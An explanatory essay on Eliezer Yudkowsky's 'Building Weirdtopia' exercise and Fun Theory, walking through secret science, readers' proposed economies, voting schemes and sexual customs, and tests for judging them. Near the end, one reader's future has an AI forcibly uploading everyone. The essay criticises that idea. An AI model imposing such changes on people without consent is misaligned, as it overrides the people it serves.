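# Building Weirdtopia: Yudkowsky's exercise in imagining strange but good futures

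## What the exercise asks and where it came from

A weirdtopia is an imagined society that violates the ideals of the person imagining it but is arguably better than that person's utopia. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, introduced the word on 12 January 2009 in *Building Weirdtopia*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the blog he then shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Most of the post is a set of instructions. Readers choose one part of life, such as the economy, and describe three versions of it: the one they would most like, the one they would least like, and one that does not follow from their ideals but might be better than the first. Yudkowsky calls these Utopia, Dystopia and Weirdtopia, or "the zig, the zag and the zog".

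The exercise includes a third version because the first two rest on the same moral sensibilities, meaning the ideals and the reactions of approval or disgust that a person already has. Yudkowsky's example is a libertarian, who would be glad to live in a world where nobody initiates violence and everyone is free to start a business, and would hate to live under heavy government regulation. The libertarian can read a description of either world and think "Guess I was right all along." Writing the Dystopia after the Utopia therefore takes little fresh thought. In Yudkowsky's own economic pair, the Dystopia mostly reverses the Utopia, replacing efficient global trade and rising living standards with trade barriers, subsidies and living standards that stay flat or fall.

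Yudkowsky completed the exercise for only one subject, the public understanding of science. In that weirdtopia, people keep science secret, behind frightening initiation rites, so that everyone can have the pleasure of discovering it. For economics, sex, government, technology and cognition, he wrote the Utopia and the Dystopia and left the Weirdtopia line blank for the reader. Readers proposed the economic and sexual weirdtopias that appear among the more than 300 comments below the post. Even the lines he filled in need careful reading, because he wrote them according to the sensibilities he had before he first tried the exercise, and he says the exercise changed some of those sensibilities.

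### Fun Theory and the dullness of utopias

The post belongs to a series of essays on Fun Theory that Yudkowsky published between December 2008 and January 2009. The LessWrong wiki entry *Fun Theory* defines the subject as the study of how to design for fun in a future society. "Fun" here means whatever would make life worth living once hardship, danger and scarcity are gone. Opponents of life extension, and sometimes of progress in general, ask what people would do with themselves in such a world, and expect them to be bored. Yudkowsky thought the question deserved a real answer, because fewer people will work towards a better future if nobody can picture one they would want to live in. His work on AI gave him another reason. The more separate ingredients a good life needs, the less likely it is that a powerful AI with carelessly chosen goals would happen to supply them all.

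Much of the theory is practical advice, which Yudkowsky summarized on 26 January 2009 in *31 Laws of Fun*. In one law, he advised authors to picture an ordinary day for someone who has lived in the good future for a while, rather than the moment when the good news arrives. A tired peasant will be delighted to hear that he never has to work again and that the streets are gold, but he may be less delighted two months later. In another, Yudkowsky warned against removing all difficulty, because making a video game easier does not always improve it. In a third, he was wary of extra choices, because he thought the promise that people can always say no reassures an outside reader but might not be much fun to live with.

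Yudkowsky had been working on the problem for seven years by then. In January 2002 he put an early version online, also titled *Fun Theory*, which tried to show that at least one kind of enjoyment need never run out. His candidate was solving new and complex problems, with emotions attached to the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. A smarter mind tires of a given puzzle sooner, because it recognizes sooner that the next one is the same. But the step from apes to humans suggested to him that, as intelligence increases, the supply of interesting puzzles grows faster than the boredom. He admitted that he lacked the mathematics to demonstrate this.

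In the 2002 essay, Yudkowsky argued that nobody could write a story about daily life after the Singularity (the arrival of intelligence far beyond human level) that present-day readers would enjoy as much as stories about their own world, because human emotions are suited to a hostile universe. He later decided that such a story might be possible, and the weirdtopia exercise grew out of his attempt to write one.

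Earlier utopias had not set an encouraging example. Yudkowsky returns most often to George Orwell's complaint about them, from an essay published in the magazine *Tribune* on 20 December 1943 under the pseudonym John Freeman. Orwell thought the first parts of *Gulliver's Travels* were probably the most devastating attack on human society ever written, but that Swift failed when he tried to describe creatures he admired. The Houyhnhnms, the wise horses of the last part, have no human failings and are "remarkably dreary". They live without quarrels or passion, and like the inhabitants of other utopias they are "chiefly concerned with avoiding fuss".

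This is a judgement of taste, and a reader who values peace and quiet may not share it. In *Eutopia is Scary*, posted about fifteen hours before the weirdtopia post, Yudkowsky argued that people who write utopias usually want to show how well things would go if everyone became a Marxist, say, or a follower of Ayn Rand, or let philosophers rule. They therefore make the resulting world look comforting and safe. Yudkowsky thought that a future which had really improved would shock and disgust a visitor from the present in some respects because it was better, just as the present would shock Benjamin Franklin.

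Yudkowsky calls a future of that kind a "eutopia". Utopia, he writes, is "reassuring, unsurprising, and dull", while eutopia is scary. The two words have been linked since 1516, when Thomas More published *Utopia*, his account of an island without private property. As Walter (2026) explains in *One man’s utopia…*, More's title is a pun on the Greek for "good place", which his spelling turns into "no place". A reader of *Building Weirdtopia* doubted that More meant the island as his own ideal society, and suggested that *Utopia* might be called the original weirdtopia. The reader has a point, since More's islanders permit divorce and let the incurably ill choose to die, while More was a Catholic who was executed for refusing to accept Henry VIII as head of the English Church. But the exercise also requires the author to think that the society that offends him might be better than the one he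 favors, and scholars still disagree about how much of the island More admired.

### The story he did not publish

Yudkowsky writes in *Eutopia is Scary* that he started from a revulsion at the idea of building a world to suit himself. He was a libertarian, an advocate of science and a transhumanist (someone who wants technology to extend human abilities and lifespans). He wanted to write about a better world in which he would be out of place, not one where someone like him could turn up and be smugly satisfied at how well all his ideas had worked. The usual ways of avoiding that didn't help. Giving the world a seamy underside or putting fanatics in charge would have meant making it worse on purpose. Letting it go wrong in the ways that libertarians and transhumanists already warn about would have produced a dystopia, which other people had already written.

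Yudkowsky began with a premise, which he calls absurd, about what a person sees on waking from cryonic suspension, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. The premise came from a corny pun that he doesn't reveal. (One reader guessed "Bayesian Conspiracy", the secret order in some of his other stories.) Whenever he thought of an idea that was arguably good and that offended him, he added it to the world. He wanted to shock himself as much as possible without ever deliberately making the future worse. So he abolished textbooks and made it as rude to talk about science in public as it is to tell people how a film ends. This went against his fond conviction that science is the public knowledge of humankind.

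When Yudkowsky combined the ideas that offended him, the result worked better in his imagination than anything he had dared to propose seriously. He now thought he had designed his serious proposals to look sober, by making everything voluntary, easy to leave and unlikely to disturb anyone else. He also began to wonder whether textbooks really did take the fun out of science, and whether personal competition was a legitimate motive, though he would previously have called it a zero-sum game, in which one person gains only what another loses. He started a sentence about his worries over peace, democracy and market economies but decided not to finish it.

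He also asked himself whether his old vision was good news mainly for people in constant danger of death or injury, and a poorer fit for the everyday lives of people who are less frightened. This is the most useful thing he took from the story, because it is an argument others can examine. Safeguards and exit signs matter a great deal to people with reason to be afraid, but how much they would matter to anyone else is an open question, which he had not raised in his serious proposals.

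The rest is Yudkowsky's report of his own reactions to a setting that nobody else could inspect. He had published only a glimpse of it at the time and was debating whether to publish more, because he found the world so seductive that he had to make an effort not to be drawn in. He suspected that a world becomes a trap when it fits one person too well, and he had not seen the same thing happen with Iain Banks's Culture novels or John C. Wright's Golden Oecumene. That suspicion is in tension with his plan, which was to build a place where he did not belong. If he was right, he had built a world that fitted him very closely, and he may already have been half ready to accept the ideas he picked to offend himself. No later world gave him the same shock. He supposed that the trick works only once, or needs a longer wait between attempts, or that at 29 he had grown too old for it.

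In the post, Yudkowsky wondered what would happen if someone else tried the same thing, and in the comments he challenged readers to name a shocking development that would lead to a better future in which they would be out of place. Losing a job to machines did not count for readers brought up to expect it. The new world also had to fail to confirm the political and moral beliefs the reader held before asking the question, and he thought anyone who took this seriously would be tempted to answer anonymously. *Building Weirdtopia* gives the same challenge a fixed form, in which the writer describes a Utopia and a Dystopia before the Weirdtopia. This has a practical advantage over the way he built his story, because the writer can check whether the third description departs from the first two or only repeats one of them with stranger details.

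### Two disclaimers and two purposes

Yudkowsky attached two disclaimers to the exercise. The first is that people's existing ideals are not necessarily wrong. He writes that originality is a goal of literature, not science, and that sometimes it is better to be right than to be new. But some of what feels like an ideal may be a cached thought, his term for an opinion that a person repeats from memory without working it out afresh, and trying to invent a world outside his own sensibilities had done him good. The second disclaimer is that the method is not universal. Plenty of interesting ideas do not fit the pattern of three descriptions, and some bad ideas do. The companion post is harsher on this point and lists "I shock you therefore I'm right" among the most annoying non sequiturs.

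The standard for a successful answer depends on its purpose. In science fiction, where originality is a legitimate goal, any nonobvious idea will do for the Weirdtopia line, and a writer whose answers for all parts of life fit together has the basis for a story setting. For Fun Theory, the Weirdtopia must also be at least arguably better than the Utopia, which Yudkowsky calls harder and more likely to lead somewhere interesting.

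The word "arguably" makes the task a little easier, since the writer has to make a case for the new world but need not believe it. The task is still odd, because the Utopia line is supposed to hold everything the writer's ideals already recommend. A better world must therefore offer something those ideals overlook or undervalue. Yudkowsky's ideal of public science, for instance, had little room for the pleasure of finding something out for oneself. When he restated the exercise two weeks later in *31 Laws of Fun*, he let nervous writers tell themselves that the third world was only arguably better than their favourite utopia, not really better. He added that they would know they were doing it right if they found their ideals changing, as his had.

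Science fiction readers adopted the word in a looser sense. By December 2010, LessWrong users were sharing examples in a thread called *Weirdtopias in science fiction*, which linked to the original post. One nomination was R. A. Lafferty's stories about Camiroi, a world whose law forbids more than thirty-nine people to gather for any entertainment, to keep citizens from becoming spectators. Another was William Tenn's "Winthrop Was Stubborn", for a future that is weird to a modern reader and delightful to the people who live there. Yudkowsky's test is different because it depends on what the author believes, and nobody in the thread asks whether Lafferty himself liked large audiences.

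## Writing the three versions

In *Building Weirdtopia*, Yudkowsky does not explain how to get from the Utopia and the Dystopia to the Weirdtopia, which is the hard part. His one finished example suggests a way, though, and with the missing steps filled in the procedure runs like this:

1. Choose one part of life, such as science or the economy.
2. Write the Utopia that your present ideals recommend.
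3. Write the Dystopia that the same ideals condemn.
4. Look for something that both descriptions take for granted.
5. Deny it.
6. Ask what good a society could get from living that way.
7. Distrust the first answer and keep looking.
8. Do the same for other parts of life, and make the answers fit together.

The first three steps and the last are Yudkowsky's. Asking what good the new world could serve is a way to meet his requirement that it be arguably better than the Utopia. Finding a shared assumption and denying it is a reconstruction from his science example. He never describes his method that way and may not have used it, since for his unpublished story he seems to have just collected ideas that offended him and might be good. The advice to keep looking comes from the post's comments. One commenter complained that few of the readers' weirdtopias had the strange appeal of secret science,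 and someone replied that people were stopping too early: "You don't have to go with your very first idea."

At least one reader looked for the "common factors" of each Utopia and Dystopia pair, though neither of Yudkowsky's lines called for this. The reader thought that both economic descriptions were about barriers to entry, low in the Utopia and high in the Dystopia, and so imagined a world where nobody enters the market at all. In this gift economy, trade is forbidden and students secretly swap notes in dark alleys. The reader tried the same approach with government but admitted that the result felt more like a "fixed utopia". Finding a shared assumption gives the writer a starting point but doesn't guarantee a good answer.

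### Secret science

In Yudkowsky's Utopia for the public understanding of science, most people have the equivalent of an undergraduate degree in something. Everyone reads good popular science books, and everyone over the age of nine understands evolution and Newtonian physics. The public treats great scientists like rock stars. In the Dystopia, people consider science boring and possibly treasonous, public discussion favors religion or crackpot theories, and the law bans stem cell research.

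The two societies differ in how much the public knows and how much it cares. Yudkowsky assumes in both that knowledge should be public. Rejecting that assumption makes science secret, but secrecy alone only creates a worse Dystopia, because people who can't read about physics will know even less of it than people who find it dull. The secrecy needs a reason, and Yudkowsky's is "to avoid spoiling the surprises".

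In his Weirdtopia, people never discuss science in public but pursue it intensely in private. Those who work together put newcomers through fearsome initiations, because people need these to feel that they have learned a secret of the universe. A stranger may know only very basic science but will have personally done revolutionary work in it, as everyone else has. The drawback Yudkowsky mentions is that people can't compare notes.

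Yudkowsky changes the measure of success as well as the rule about secrecy, from how much people know in the Utopia to whether they found it out for themselves in the Weirdtopia. If ten people independently discover gravity, nine of them have wasted their time by the Utopia's standard, but all ten have made a great discovery by the Weirdtopia's.

Yudkowsky had proposed secret science about ten months earlier, in March 2008, in *To Spread Science, Keep It Secret*, but for a different purpose. He began with a claim from social psychology that people value things more when they seem scarce. The effect is especially strong for information, he wrote, because people try harder to get what they believe is secret and value it more once they have it. He argued that people therefore assume freely available science can't be important, and join cults that hide their great truths, even when those truths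 are gibberish. Hardly anyone bothers to learn how a light bulb works, for example, because anyone can buy one in a supermarket.

Yudkowsky imagined selling the secret of natural selection for $2,000, after a ceremony with torches, robes and the sacrifice of an ox. Initiates who then saw the fossils would think it the most brilliant idea they had ever heard, and would laugh at any cult that instead told them about a creator 6,000 years ago. Ordinary cults would struggle, because people would ask why their leaders couldn't put on demonstrations as physicists do.

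In the 2008 essay, secrecy serves an ideal Yudkowsky already held, that more people should learn science. He still gave that purpose in a comment on *Eutopia is Scary*, where he suggested hiding the textbooks "to spread science more effectively". In the essay, he mentions the pleasure of discovery mainly as an aside, suggesting that initiates might have to put together some of the evidence themselves, which would be inefficient but fun. In the exercise, that pleasure is the main reason for the secrecy. The change matters because a world that uses secrecy to produce a well-educated public is really the Utopia with a better way of getting people to learn science.

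He also wrote in 2008 that he was not seriously proposing to undo five hundred years of scientific openness, "at least, not at the moment". He considered efficiency important for now, especially in medical research. He wanted readers to imagine the robes and masks so that they would value science as highly as cult members value their secrets. He also warned them against any organization that has the robes and masks but doesn't show its data.

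Readers still objected. A practicing scientist wrote that public peer review helps keep scientific work rigorous, and that walling science off behind ritual would hamper self-criticism and magnify its existing flaws. Another pointed out that most secret cults survive by demanding obedience and forbidding anyone to examine their beliefs. A third expected cargo cults, groups that copy the outward forms of a thing without understanding it. This reader argued that most religious people never join an esoteric order and are content to know enough doctrine to show that they belong.

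Others doubted the psychology. One observed that people give Bibles away and the public still thinks highly of their contents. A British reader noted that fewer young people were choosing science and that media studies usually got the blame, though it is no more secret than physics. Another thought Yudkowsky was trying to attract the wrong people. Those who had met science at school and ignored it might join a mathematics cult for the companionship, while those who would have studied mathematics anyway might tire of the rituals and leave.

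These are good objections to secrecy as a way of spreading science, but most of them are weaker against the Weirdtopia, which isn't meant to recruit people to science. If nobody is waiting for a cure, people do little harm by spending years rediscovering what others already know. The need for criticism is harder to answer. Someone working alone has nobody to point out mistakes and could be wrong for a lifetime without knowing it, so the initiated groups would have to check one another's work.

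The most awkward objection to the Weirdtopia came from a reader who found it unappealing and wrote, "Finding knowledge for me is about sharing it later." Another imagined spending months discovering something like gravity and then realizing that they could never tell anyone. If telling people is a large part of the pleasure of discovery, secrecy spoils the pleasure it was supposed to protect. One reply suggested finding the "Newtonian Conspiracy" and celebrating with its members, which at least allows sharing among people who already know.

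Another reader asked why the secrets had to concern the physical world, when people could invent new rules that were more fun to learn. Online role-playing games already work a little like secret science, because players discover the rules of the game world for themselves unless they choose to look up other players' results. If the secrets were invented, knowledge of real medicine and engineering would stay public, but the initiation rites would lose some of the satisfaction they were meant to provide, because nobody would be learning a secret of the actual universe.

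### Economics, sex and government

Yudkowsky's economic Utopia is "flat and ultra-efficient". Economies of scale lower prices, and most people run their own businesses because starting one is easy. The right person does each job in the right place, following David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. Under this law, everyone can gain by specializing in the work that requires them to give up the least and trading for the rest. When something goes wrong, investors who agreed to take the risk absorb the loss.

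The Dystopia has trade barriers, and its corporations exploit regulations to keep out new competitors. Its financial system rewards the wrong behavior and funds unproductive investments, and people who are supposed to act for others often fail them. In both descriptions, Yudkowsky assumes that an economy exists to give people more goods at lower cost and that trade is the way to do this.

His sexual Utopia follows the novels of science fiction writer Spider Robinson. Nobody is jealous, and nobody is embarrassed by what arouses them. Men and women are completely equal, and everyone is bisexual, open to several partners, and willing to take either the dominant or the submissive role. People regard sex in public much as they regard eating in public, provided the participants clean up afterwards. In the Dystopia, 10% of women have never had an orgasm, states pass laws against gay marriage, and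 prostitution is illegal. Both versions rest on the assumption that shame, jealousy and prohibition only get in the way of good sex, so a society improves as it gets rid of them.

In the governmental Utopia, the chief rule is that nobody may initiate violence. Citizens settle any remaining public questions by well-reasoned debate and a majority vote, directly or through representatives. Private bodies produce the law and cooperate to enforce a few worldwide rules, such as a ban on slavery. In the Dystopia, a tyrant or a small group holds power. Politicians stay in office by corrupting electronic voting machines, intimidating voters and designing voting systems that make it hard for opponents to coordinate. Government is an unpleasant business with little competition, and moving to another region is hard. In both cases, Yudkowsky assumes that good government depends on the choices of the governed,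 who should be able to vote their rulers out or leave.

These pairs can be read in other ways, as the reader who started from barriers to entry showed. A writer who gets nothing interesting from denying one assumption can look for another.

Some readers thought several of the dystopias resembled the real world. One called them "almost one-to-one mappings of the real world", apart from the dystopia on cognition, and asked whether Yudkowsky had done it on purpose. Another wondered whether he was "taking potshots at reality". This reader suspected so because of the figure of 10% of women, since someone trying to imagine the worst plausible world would have chosen 90% or more. Voters in California, Arizona and Florida had approved bans on gay marriage in November 2008, two months before the post, and the financial system was in its worst crisis for decades.

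The Dystopia can reasonably resemble the present, since many people's ideals conflict with much of the society they live in. Listing complaints about the present is a quick way to write a Dystopia, and the complaints are specific enough to show what the writer takes for granted. But the Utopia may then become the same list with every complaint fixed, and leave out anything the writer has never had reason to complain about.

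Anyone doing the exercise seriously should also write their own Utopia and Dystopia, because Yudkowsky's versions express his ideals. One reader wrote that his sexual Utopia already "seems pretty damn weirdtopia to me". If that reader wrote a Weirdtopia by rejecting Yudkowsky's assumptions, they might end up with something they already comfortably believe.

### Filling in the economic blank

In his economic pair, Yudkowsky assumes that people are better off when they can get more goods from one another at lower cost. To deny this, a writer has to imagine people who think it better not to need other people's goods. Simply abolishing trade would take Yudkowsky's Dystopia further unless people got something in return, because a household that can't trade faces the highest possible trade barrier. One reader proposed roughly this, a world with no economy in which everyone lives self-sufficiently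 on an isolated farm, as on Solaria, a planet in Isaac Asimov's novels.

Another reader, Daniel Franke, supplied a reason for living this way. In his answer, people disapprove of wealth because they think it decadent and, in a sense, cheating, not because they value equality. One of their highest virtues is a peculiar kind of self-sufficiency, which means using one's wits to stay safe and comfortable and doing as much as possible with as little as possible. Nobody owns land. People loosely own what they make with their own hands, and accepting the products of someone else's labor is a vice. They may freely exchange knowledge and techniques. Knowing what others have discovered earns no moral credit, but working something out for oneself earns the same respect however many people have done it before.

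Franke's world would make people more competent. In Yudkowsky's Utopia, someone can live very well by doing one small task and buying everything else, and may never learn to cook, mend or build. In Franke's world, that person would have to become good at many things. There would also be more respect to go round, because inventing something first would not stop others from earning respect for inventing it too. Yudkowsky seems to have admired independence, since most people in his Utopia run their own businesses. Franke's world takes that independence much further, because business owners still depend on customers and suppliers.

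The loss of goods would be large, and a small example shows where it comes from. Suppose that in a day Ann can bake 12 loaves or sew 6 shirts, while Ben can bake 4 loaves or sew 4 shirts. Ann is better at both. If each spends half the day on each task, they make 8 loaves and 5 shirts in total. If Ben sews all day, and Ann sews one shirt and bakes for the rest of the day, they make 10 loaves and the same 5 shirts. They get the two extra loaves without working longer because Ann could bake two loaves in the time she takes to sew a shirt, while Ben could bake only one. If people refuse to accept each other's products, they give up those two loaves.

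They also give up the gains from specializing. Econlib's *Man Does Not Live by Food Alone*, a response to an internet meme about self-sufficiency in food, follows Adam Smith in treating the division of labor as the source of prosperity. It argues that specializing in even one crop would quickly raise productivity substantially. Free exchange of techniques would recover part of the loss, because someone who teaches a neighbor to make soap still knows how to make it. But it wouldn't help with goods that no single person can make, such as computer chips. Better tools would let a household do more for itself, but they would also help people who trade, so the sacrifice might never shrink.

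Franke also doesn't mention babies, the seriously ill or the very old. They can't live by their wits, and under his rules as written they would be guilty of a vice whenever someone fed them. He could easily exempt them, but his people would then have to decide who needed help and who was being decadent.

Whether competence is worth the lost goods depends on how much people have to begin with. Two loaves matter a great deal to the hungry. Giving up some goods for skill and self-respect is easier to defend in a society with plenty of everything, which is the kind Fun Theory is about. But anyone in the Utopia could choose to live this way as a hobby. A defender of Franke's world would have to argue that the virtue depends on other people sharing it, because it is hard to take pride in a homemade chair when the neighbors think it odd not to buy one.

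The advice to keep looking applies here too. A later answer in the thread describes people who are nearly self-sufficient but barter foods and spices because nobody can hunt or grow every kind. Those who enjoy trading build up a huge hoard of one or two goods over a few days and then throw a big party. In this version people can trade for pleasure again, which recovers some of what Franke's people lose. An admirer of markets would also find it easier to accept, so it does less to unsettle the ideals Yudkowsky started with.

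The last step is to check whether the answers for different parts of life fit in the same world. In both Franke's economy and Yudkowsky's secret science, people can take pride in discovering what others already know. The two conflict, though, because Franke's people exchange knowledge freely and Yudkowsky's can't share what they discover. Keeping both science and technique secret would make self-sufficiency brutal, since every household would have to reinvent soap, while making both public would remove the surprises. One compromise would be to let people teach techniques but not explanations, so a neighbor could show someone how to make soap and leave them to discover why it cleans.

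A reader's answer for technology would fit this arrangement fairly well. In it, people may use a device only after mastering the one it replaced. They must learn to handle a horse before driving a car, and may use a calculator only for sums they could do on paper. The reader suggested exempting medicine to keep the idea from becoming a simple dystopia, and conceded that the rule would probably not be worth the trouble unless people lived much longer.

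## Telling a better world from a merely strange one

An early commenter on *Building Weirdtopia* wrote that most of the other answers were "random SF Weirdtopias" and that many were really just utopias or dystopias. The commenter still gave credit to four readers, including Joe, Edward and Tomasz. Joe had imagined a morality police that people ask for because they miss the thrill of breaking a taboo. Edward had imagined a president who doesn't know he is president. Tomasz got credit for a single detail, a Middle East still at war, but with sexual subcultures in place of religions and nations.

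Mike Blume's answer grew out of a joke. A reader had proposed a society that settles every conflict by consensus or by moving away, and someone replied, "I'm not moving. You move." In Blume's society, both sides can stay. It relies on Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of the world. Two quarrelling factions measure the spin of an electron. One result instantly kills the first faction and the other kills the second, so each faction survives in one branch and no longer has to share the place. This is better than arguing only for people who don't consider their death in one branch a loss as long as they live on in the other.

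The commenter didn't explain what set these four apart. Being better than Utopia can't be the whole explanation, since hardly anyone would choose Tomasz's war.

### Better, or arguably better

Readers later argued about the standard after someone proposed a world where everyone is celibate every other year. Each year would run from birthday to birthday, so people would look for partners on the same cycle, and there would be tragic couples born exactly a year apart. The first reply asked why this would be an improvement and warned against letting "weirdtopia" mean any odd custom. Another reader thought a possible improvement was enough, because a world that was undoubtedly better would just be a utopia. A third drew a distinction the others had missed, between a world that is only possibly better and one that is definitely better but looks that way only after the reader gets over some initial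 disgust.

Yudkowsky asked for an arguable improvement but didn't say how good the argument has to be. One defender of the celibate years thought they would have many of the benefits of serial monogamy and make people plan their lives, and another liked the idea of a productive year without relationship drama. The first defender then admitted that they didn't really think it was an improvement, only that it was no worse than many other answers. Someone replied that a society isn't a weirdtopia if its own advocate rejects it on reflection.

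That is stricter than Yudkowsky's rule, which requires the writer to argue that the world is better but not to believe it. The argument is weak by either standard. Readers asked why a mismatched couple couldn't apply to change cycles, and whether custom, law or biology enforced the year off. Nobody answered either question, and it is hard to argue whether a society is better without knowing what happens to people who break its main rule.

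### Four tests from Fun Theory

Several of the rules in *31 Laws of Fun* can serve as tests. The most useful is the advice to picture a typical day some time after the novelty of the good news has worn off, because it makes a world that is exciting only to hear about less appealing and gives a reader's initial disgust time to fade.

The second test is whether the society has removed drudgery while keeping worthwhile challenges. The third is whether living there makes people stronger. Yudkowsky thought people in a good future should seem more formidable than people today, and he disliked futures in which people press buttons that do ever more incomprehensible things for them.

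The last test is whether a world contains options that do harm just by being available. People choosing between things that differ in many ways tend to dwell on what they gave up. A shortcut past a challenge also makes the challenge feel less real, even to someone who refuses to use it. In Yudkowsky's extreme case, people constantly face dangerous temptations, such as a very addictive drug, and a single lapse of willpower in a lifetime could ruin them.

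These are Yudkowsky's own views about a good life, and a contented hermit may see no reason to become formidable. The test about options also needs care, because a censor could use it to defend almost any ban. Yudkowsky limited it himself, writing that once people are strong enough to hurt themselves without outside help, stopping them may be too much interference.

### Unknowing presidents and painful votes

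In Edward's "double-blind democracy", a lottery picks a new president every year, and nobody tells the winner. Monitors follow the president around and write down anything that sounds like a decree. Decrees that don't violate the constitution become law, but only after the year ends, so that the president doesn't find out. A small legislature handles wars and treaties. One reader objected that a system without voting is hardly a democracy.

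Choosing rulers by lot is an old idea, and another reader pointed out that Athens was famous for it. What's new in Edward's version is that the rulers don't know they hold office. Edward didn't spell out the benefits, but this would keep rulers from campaigning for the office, and lobbyists wouldn't know whom to flatter.

Anyone might be president, so any complaint about parking might become law. Some people would be careful what they said, and others would make speeches in everyday conversation. Real power would belong to the monitors, who know who the president is and decide which remarks count as decrees. The president gets no briefing, hears no opposing argument and learns nothing from the job, so the system does little to make people stronger.

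Edward's idea also does little to address Yudkowsky's complaint in the *Laws* that almost nobody in a modern country has any real influence over its politics, while our ancestors lived in bands of around 50 and had some. In a country of 300 million, each person would have a one in 300 million chance of being president in a given year, while in a group of 50 adults, each would rule about once every 50 years. The idea might be more fun in a village, but the secret would soon get out.

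Another reader began from a real weakness of majority voting, which counts how many people support something but ignores how much they care. Voters could exaggerate if asked to rate their own feelings, so this reader's voting machine has a lever that gives an electric shock that gets stronger every second. The longer a voter holds on, the more votes they cast.

Suppose each second of holding the lever counts as one vote. Sixty people mildly want a new road and hold the lever for one second each, while forty people who would lose their homes hold it for three. The road loses by 120 votes to 60, though it would have won an ordinary election. If two more supporters who can't feel pain each hold the lever for a minute, they add 120 votes and the road wins by 180 to 120. The vote total depends on both how much people care and how well they tolerate pain, and there is no way to separate the two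 from the total alone.

The author anticipated this. In the story, the society lasts several centuries before a tiny cabal of people born unable to feel pain takes over. Asked how that would work, a commenter explained that such people could vote heavily even on matters they didn't care about, like a series of tedious procedural changes that together open a loophole.

The strange part may also be unnecessary. The society could give everyone a fixed number of votes a year to divide among the issues as they liked. Someone who cared about the road could put most of their votes there and go without a say elsewhere. Anyone who exaggerated how much they cared would lose influence on other issues, but nobody would be hurt. A writer can test any answer by removing the offensive part and checking whether the benefit disappears too. In Yudkowsky's secret science it does, because people can't rediscover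 what others have already told them. Removing the pain from the lever keeps most of the benefit and leaves a sensible proposal for electoral reform.

### The restored taboo and the compulsory course

Joe modelled his answer on secret science. He supposed that taboo matters to desire as the unknown matters to curiosity. In his future, an era of total acceptance has taken the fun out of sex, so people demand a strict morality police. They expect everyone both to seek forbidden thrills and to help punish anyone who does.

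This does well on the last of the four tests. In Yudkowsky's sexual Utopia nothing is forbidden, so a couple who want to feel that they are breaking a rule can only pretend. Joe's police give them a real rule to break. The benefit also depends on the offensive part, the policing, because a taboo soon disappears if nobody enforces it.

The difficulty is deciding how harsh to make the punishment. If it is harsh, some people will suffer for ordinary affection, and the society becomes the Dystopia with a better justification. If it is only a game, the thrill may fade again. People who dislike both danger and informing on their neighbors would also be uncomfortable there.

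A later reader tried to keep the fear but remove the harm by having only one region ban sex. People choose to live there after agreeing to have their memories of the outside world blocked. They believe the police will exile them to the desert, but the police actually send them home, where they get their memories back and may sign up again. Other readers hated it. One said they would spend the whole time worrying that they had agreed to something like this, and another expected to wake every morning wondering which memories the government had taken. Yudkowsky's advice in the *Laws* was to try changing people's surroundings before changing their minds, and the readers' reaction is a good argument for it.

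The worst of the prominent answers on sex made sexual education compulsory and practical, so that everyone would leave school understanding the whole range of human relationships, including jealousy, betrayal and loss. A reader asked about a student who didn't want to take part. The writer offered some ways to opt out, such as a religious exemption, then suggested that the inhabitants might have a notion of consent "that deeply appalls us". The writer added that this wasn't a policy proposal and that weirdtopias are supposed to be weird.

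That reply doesn't answer the objection. Forcing students into sexual experience is abuse, and calling the society weird gives no reason to think otherwise. If "they see it differently" were an adequate defense, it would excuse every dystopia. Another reader remarked that most people in any high school class never agreed to be there.

A milder idea in the same answer led to a better argument. One admirer thought everyone should have their heart broken once, because people can't understand what is at stake in love until they have. Another reader called this torture. A defender compared it to vaccination, which also changes the body permanently, and an opponent asked whether everyone should also go to war once to learn the value of peace. Someone who had been happy in love without ever having their heart broken reported that the experience was pleasant and not meaningless.

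The most useful suggestion was to find a way to teach the lesson without the harm. One reader argued that if the value lies in having suffered, a society with good enough technology could give people the memory without the event. Another would have settled for teaching people how to cope. Both proposals keep most of the benefit without forcing anyone to suffer, which suggests that most of the benefit didn't depend on the suffering.

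### How answers go wrong

The easiest failure to spot is an odd custom with no benefit. In one answer about government, any rhyming couplet anyone speaks becomes law, and think tanks hire thousands of poets. The idea is funny, but a limerick would work as well as a couplet. If a writer can swap one strange rule for another without losing anything, the rule probably has no purpose.

A more elaborate example is a monarchy in which the ruler's children grow up in poor foster families without knowing who they are. Secret tests later measure their wisdom, responsibility and compassion. Those who pass inherit the throne, and those who fail die. When a reader asked why the society didn't just pick people at random, the author replied that the ruler's children were more likely to pass, that their parents would have a motive to improve life for the poor, and that random selection "wasn't weird enough".

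The same monarchy is also a dystopia in disguise. Another reader pointed out that every child in the kingdom would grow up knowing that they might be a secret heir, and might die for not being good enough, though the official description mentions only the handful of real heirs. An answer of this kind looks attractive while the writer describes only the winners, and stops looking attractive when somebody asks about the people it harms. Yudkowsky wrote in *Eutopia is Scary* that he did not have hidden flaws of this kind in mind.

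Other writers impose one way of life on everybody. A reader complained that people kept describing what everyone would do, when humans who could alter their own minds would probably split into millions of groups with different tastes. The word "everyone" is a warning sign but not proof of failure, since some benefits depend on everyone taking part. Secret science, for example, wouldn't survive if many people published their results. But a writer who needs everyone to join has to explain why a willing minority wouldn't be enough.

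Some imagined futures offer benefits that mainly their author would want. One reader described a future in which an AI forcibly uploads everybody, turning their minds into software, and gives each person a private universe to fill with simulated companions if they wish. The reader admitted that this was close to a personal utopia. Someone replied that it was the kind of future they had grown up with and were trying to get away from. Yudkowsky's *Laws* also count against it, since he thought that reducing people's need for one another made life poorer.

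Another reader was more candid about whose wishes their proposal served. They imagined a society where a fair level of romantic and sexual satisfaction is a basic right. Workers get five days' leave a year to find or keep a partner, and someone whose lover leaves because of their long hours can sue the employer. The reader found this creepy, but at 18 or even 21 would have thought it arguably better than the permissive Utopia, which is little use to people whom nobody wants. Loneliness is common, so others would benefit too, but it is unclear whether the state could guarantee this right without forcing someone else to fulfill it.

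### The tests on published fiction

R. A. Lafferty's planet Camiroi, which limits any entertainment to thirty-nine people, does better than most of the readers' answers. *Weirdtopias in science fiction* describes several of its other rules. Apart from certain official notices, nobody may issue more than thirty-nine copies of any writing in a month. A father who twice in five years asks a specialist for something he should be able to do himself, such as simple surgery, loses his citizenship. Schools teach children to read slowly enough to remember everything, and students in the world government course govern a world for three or four months.

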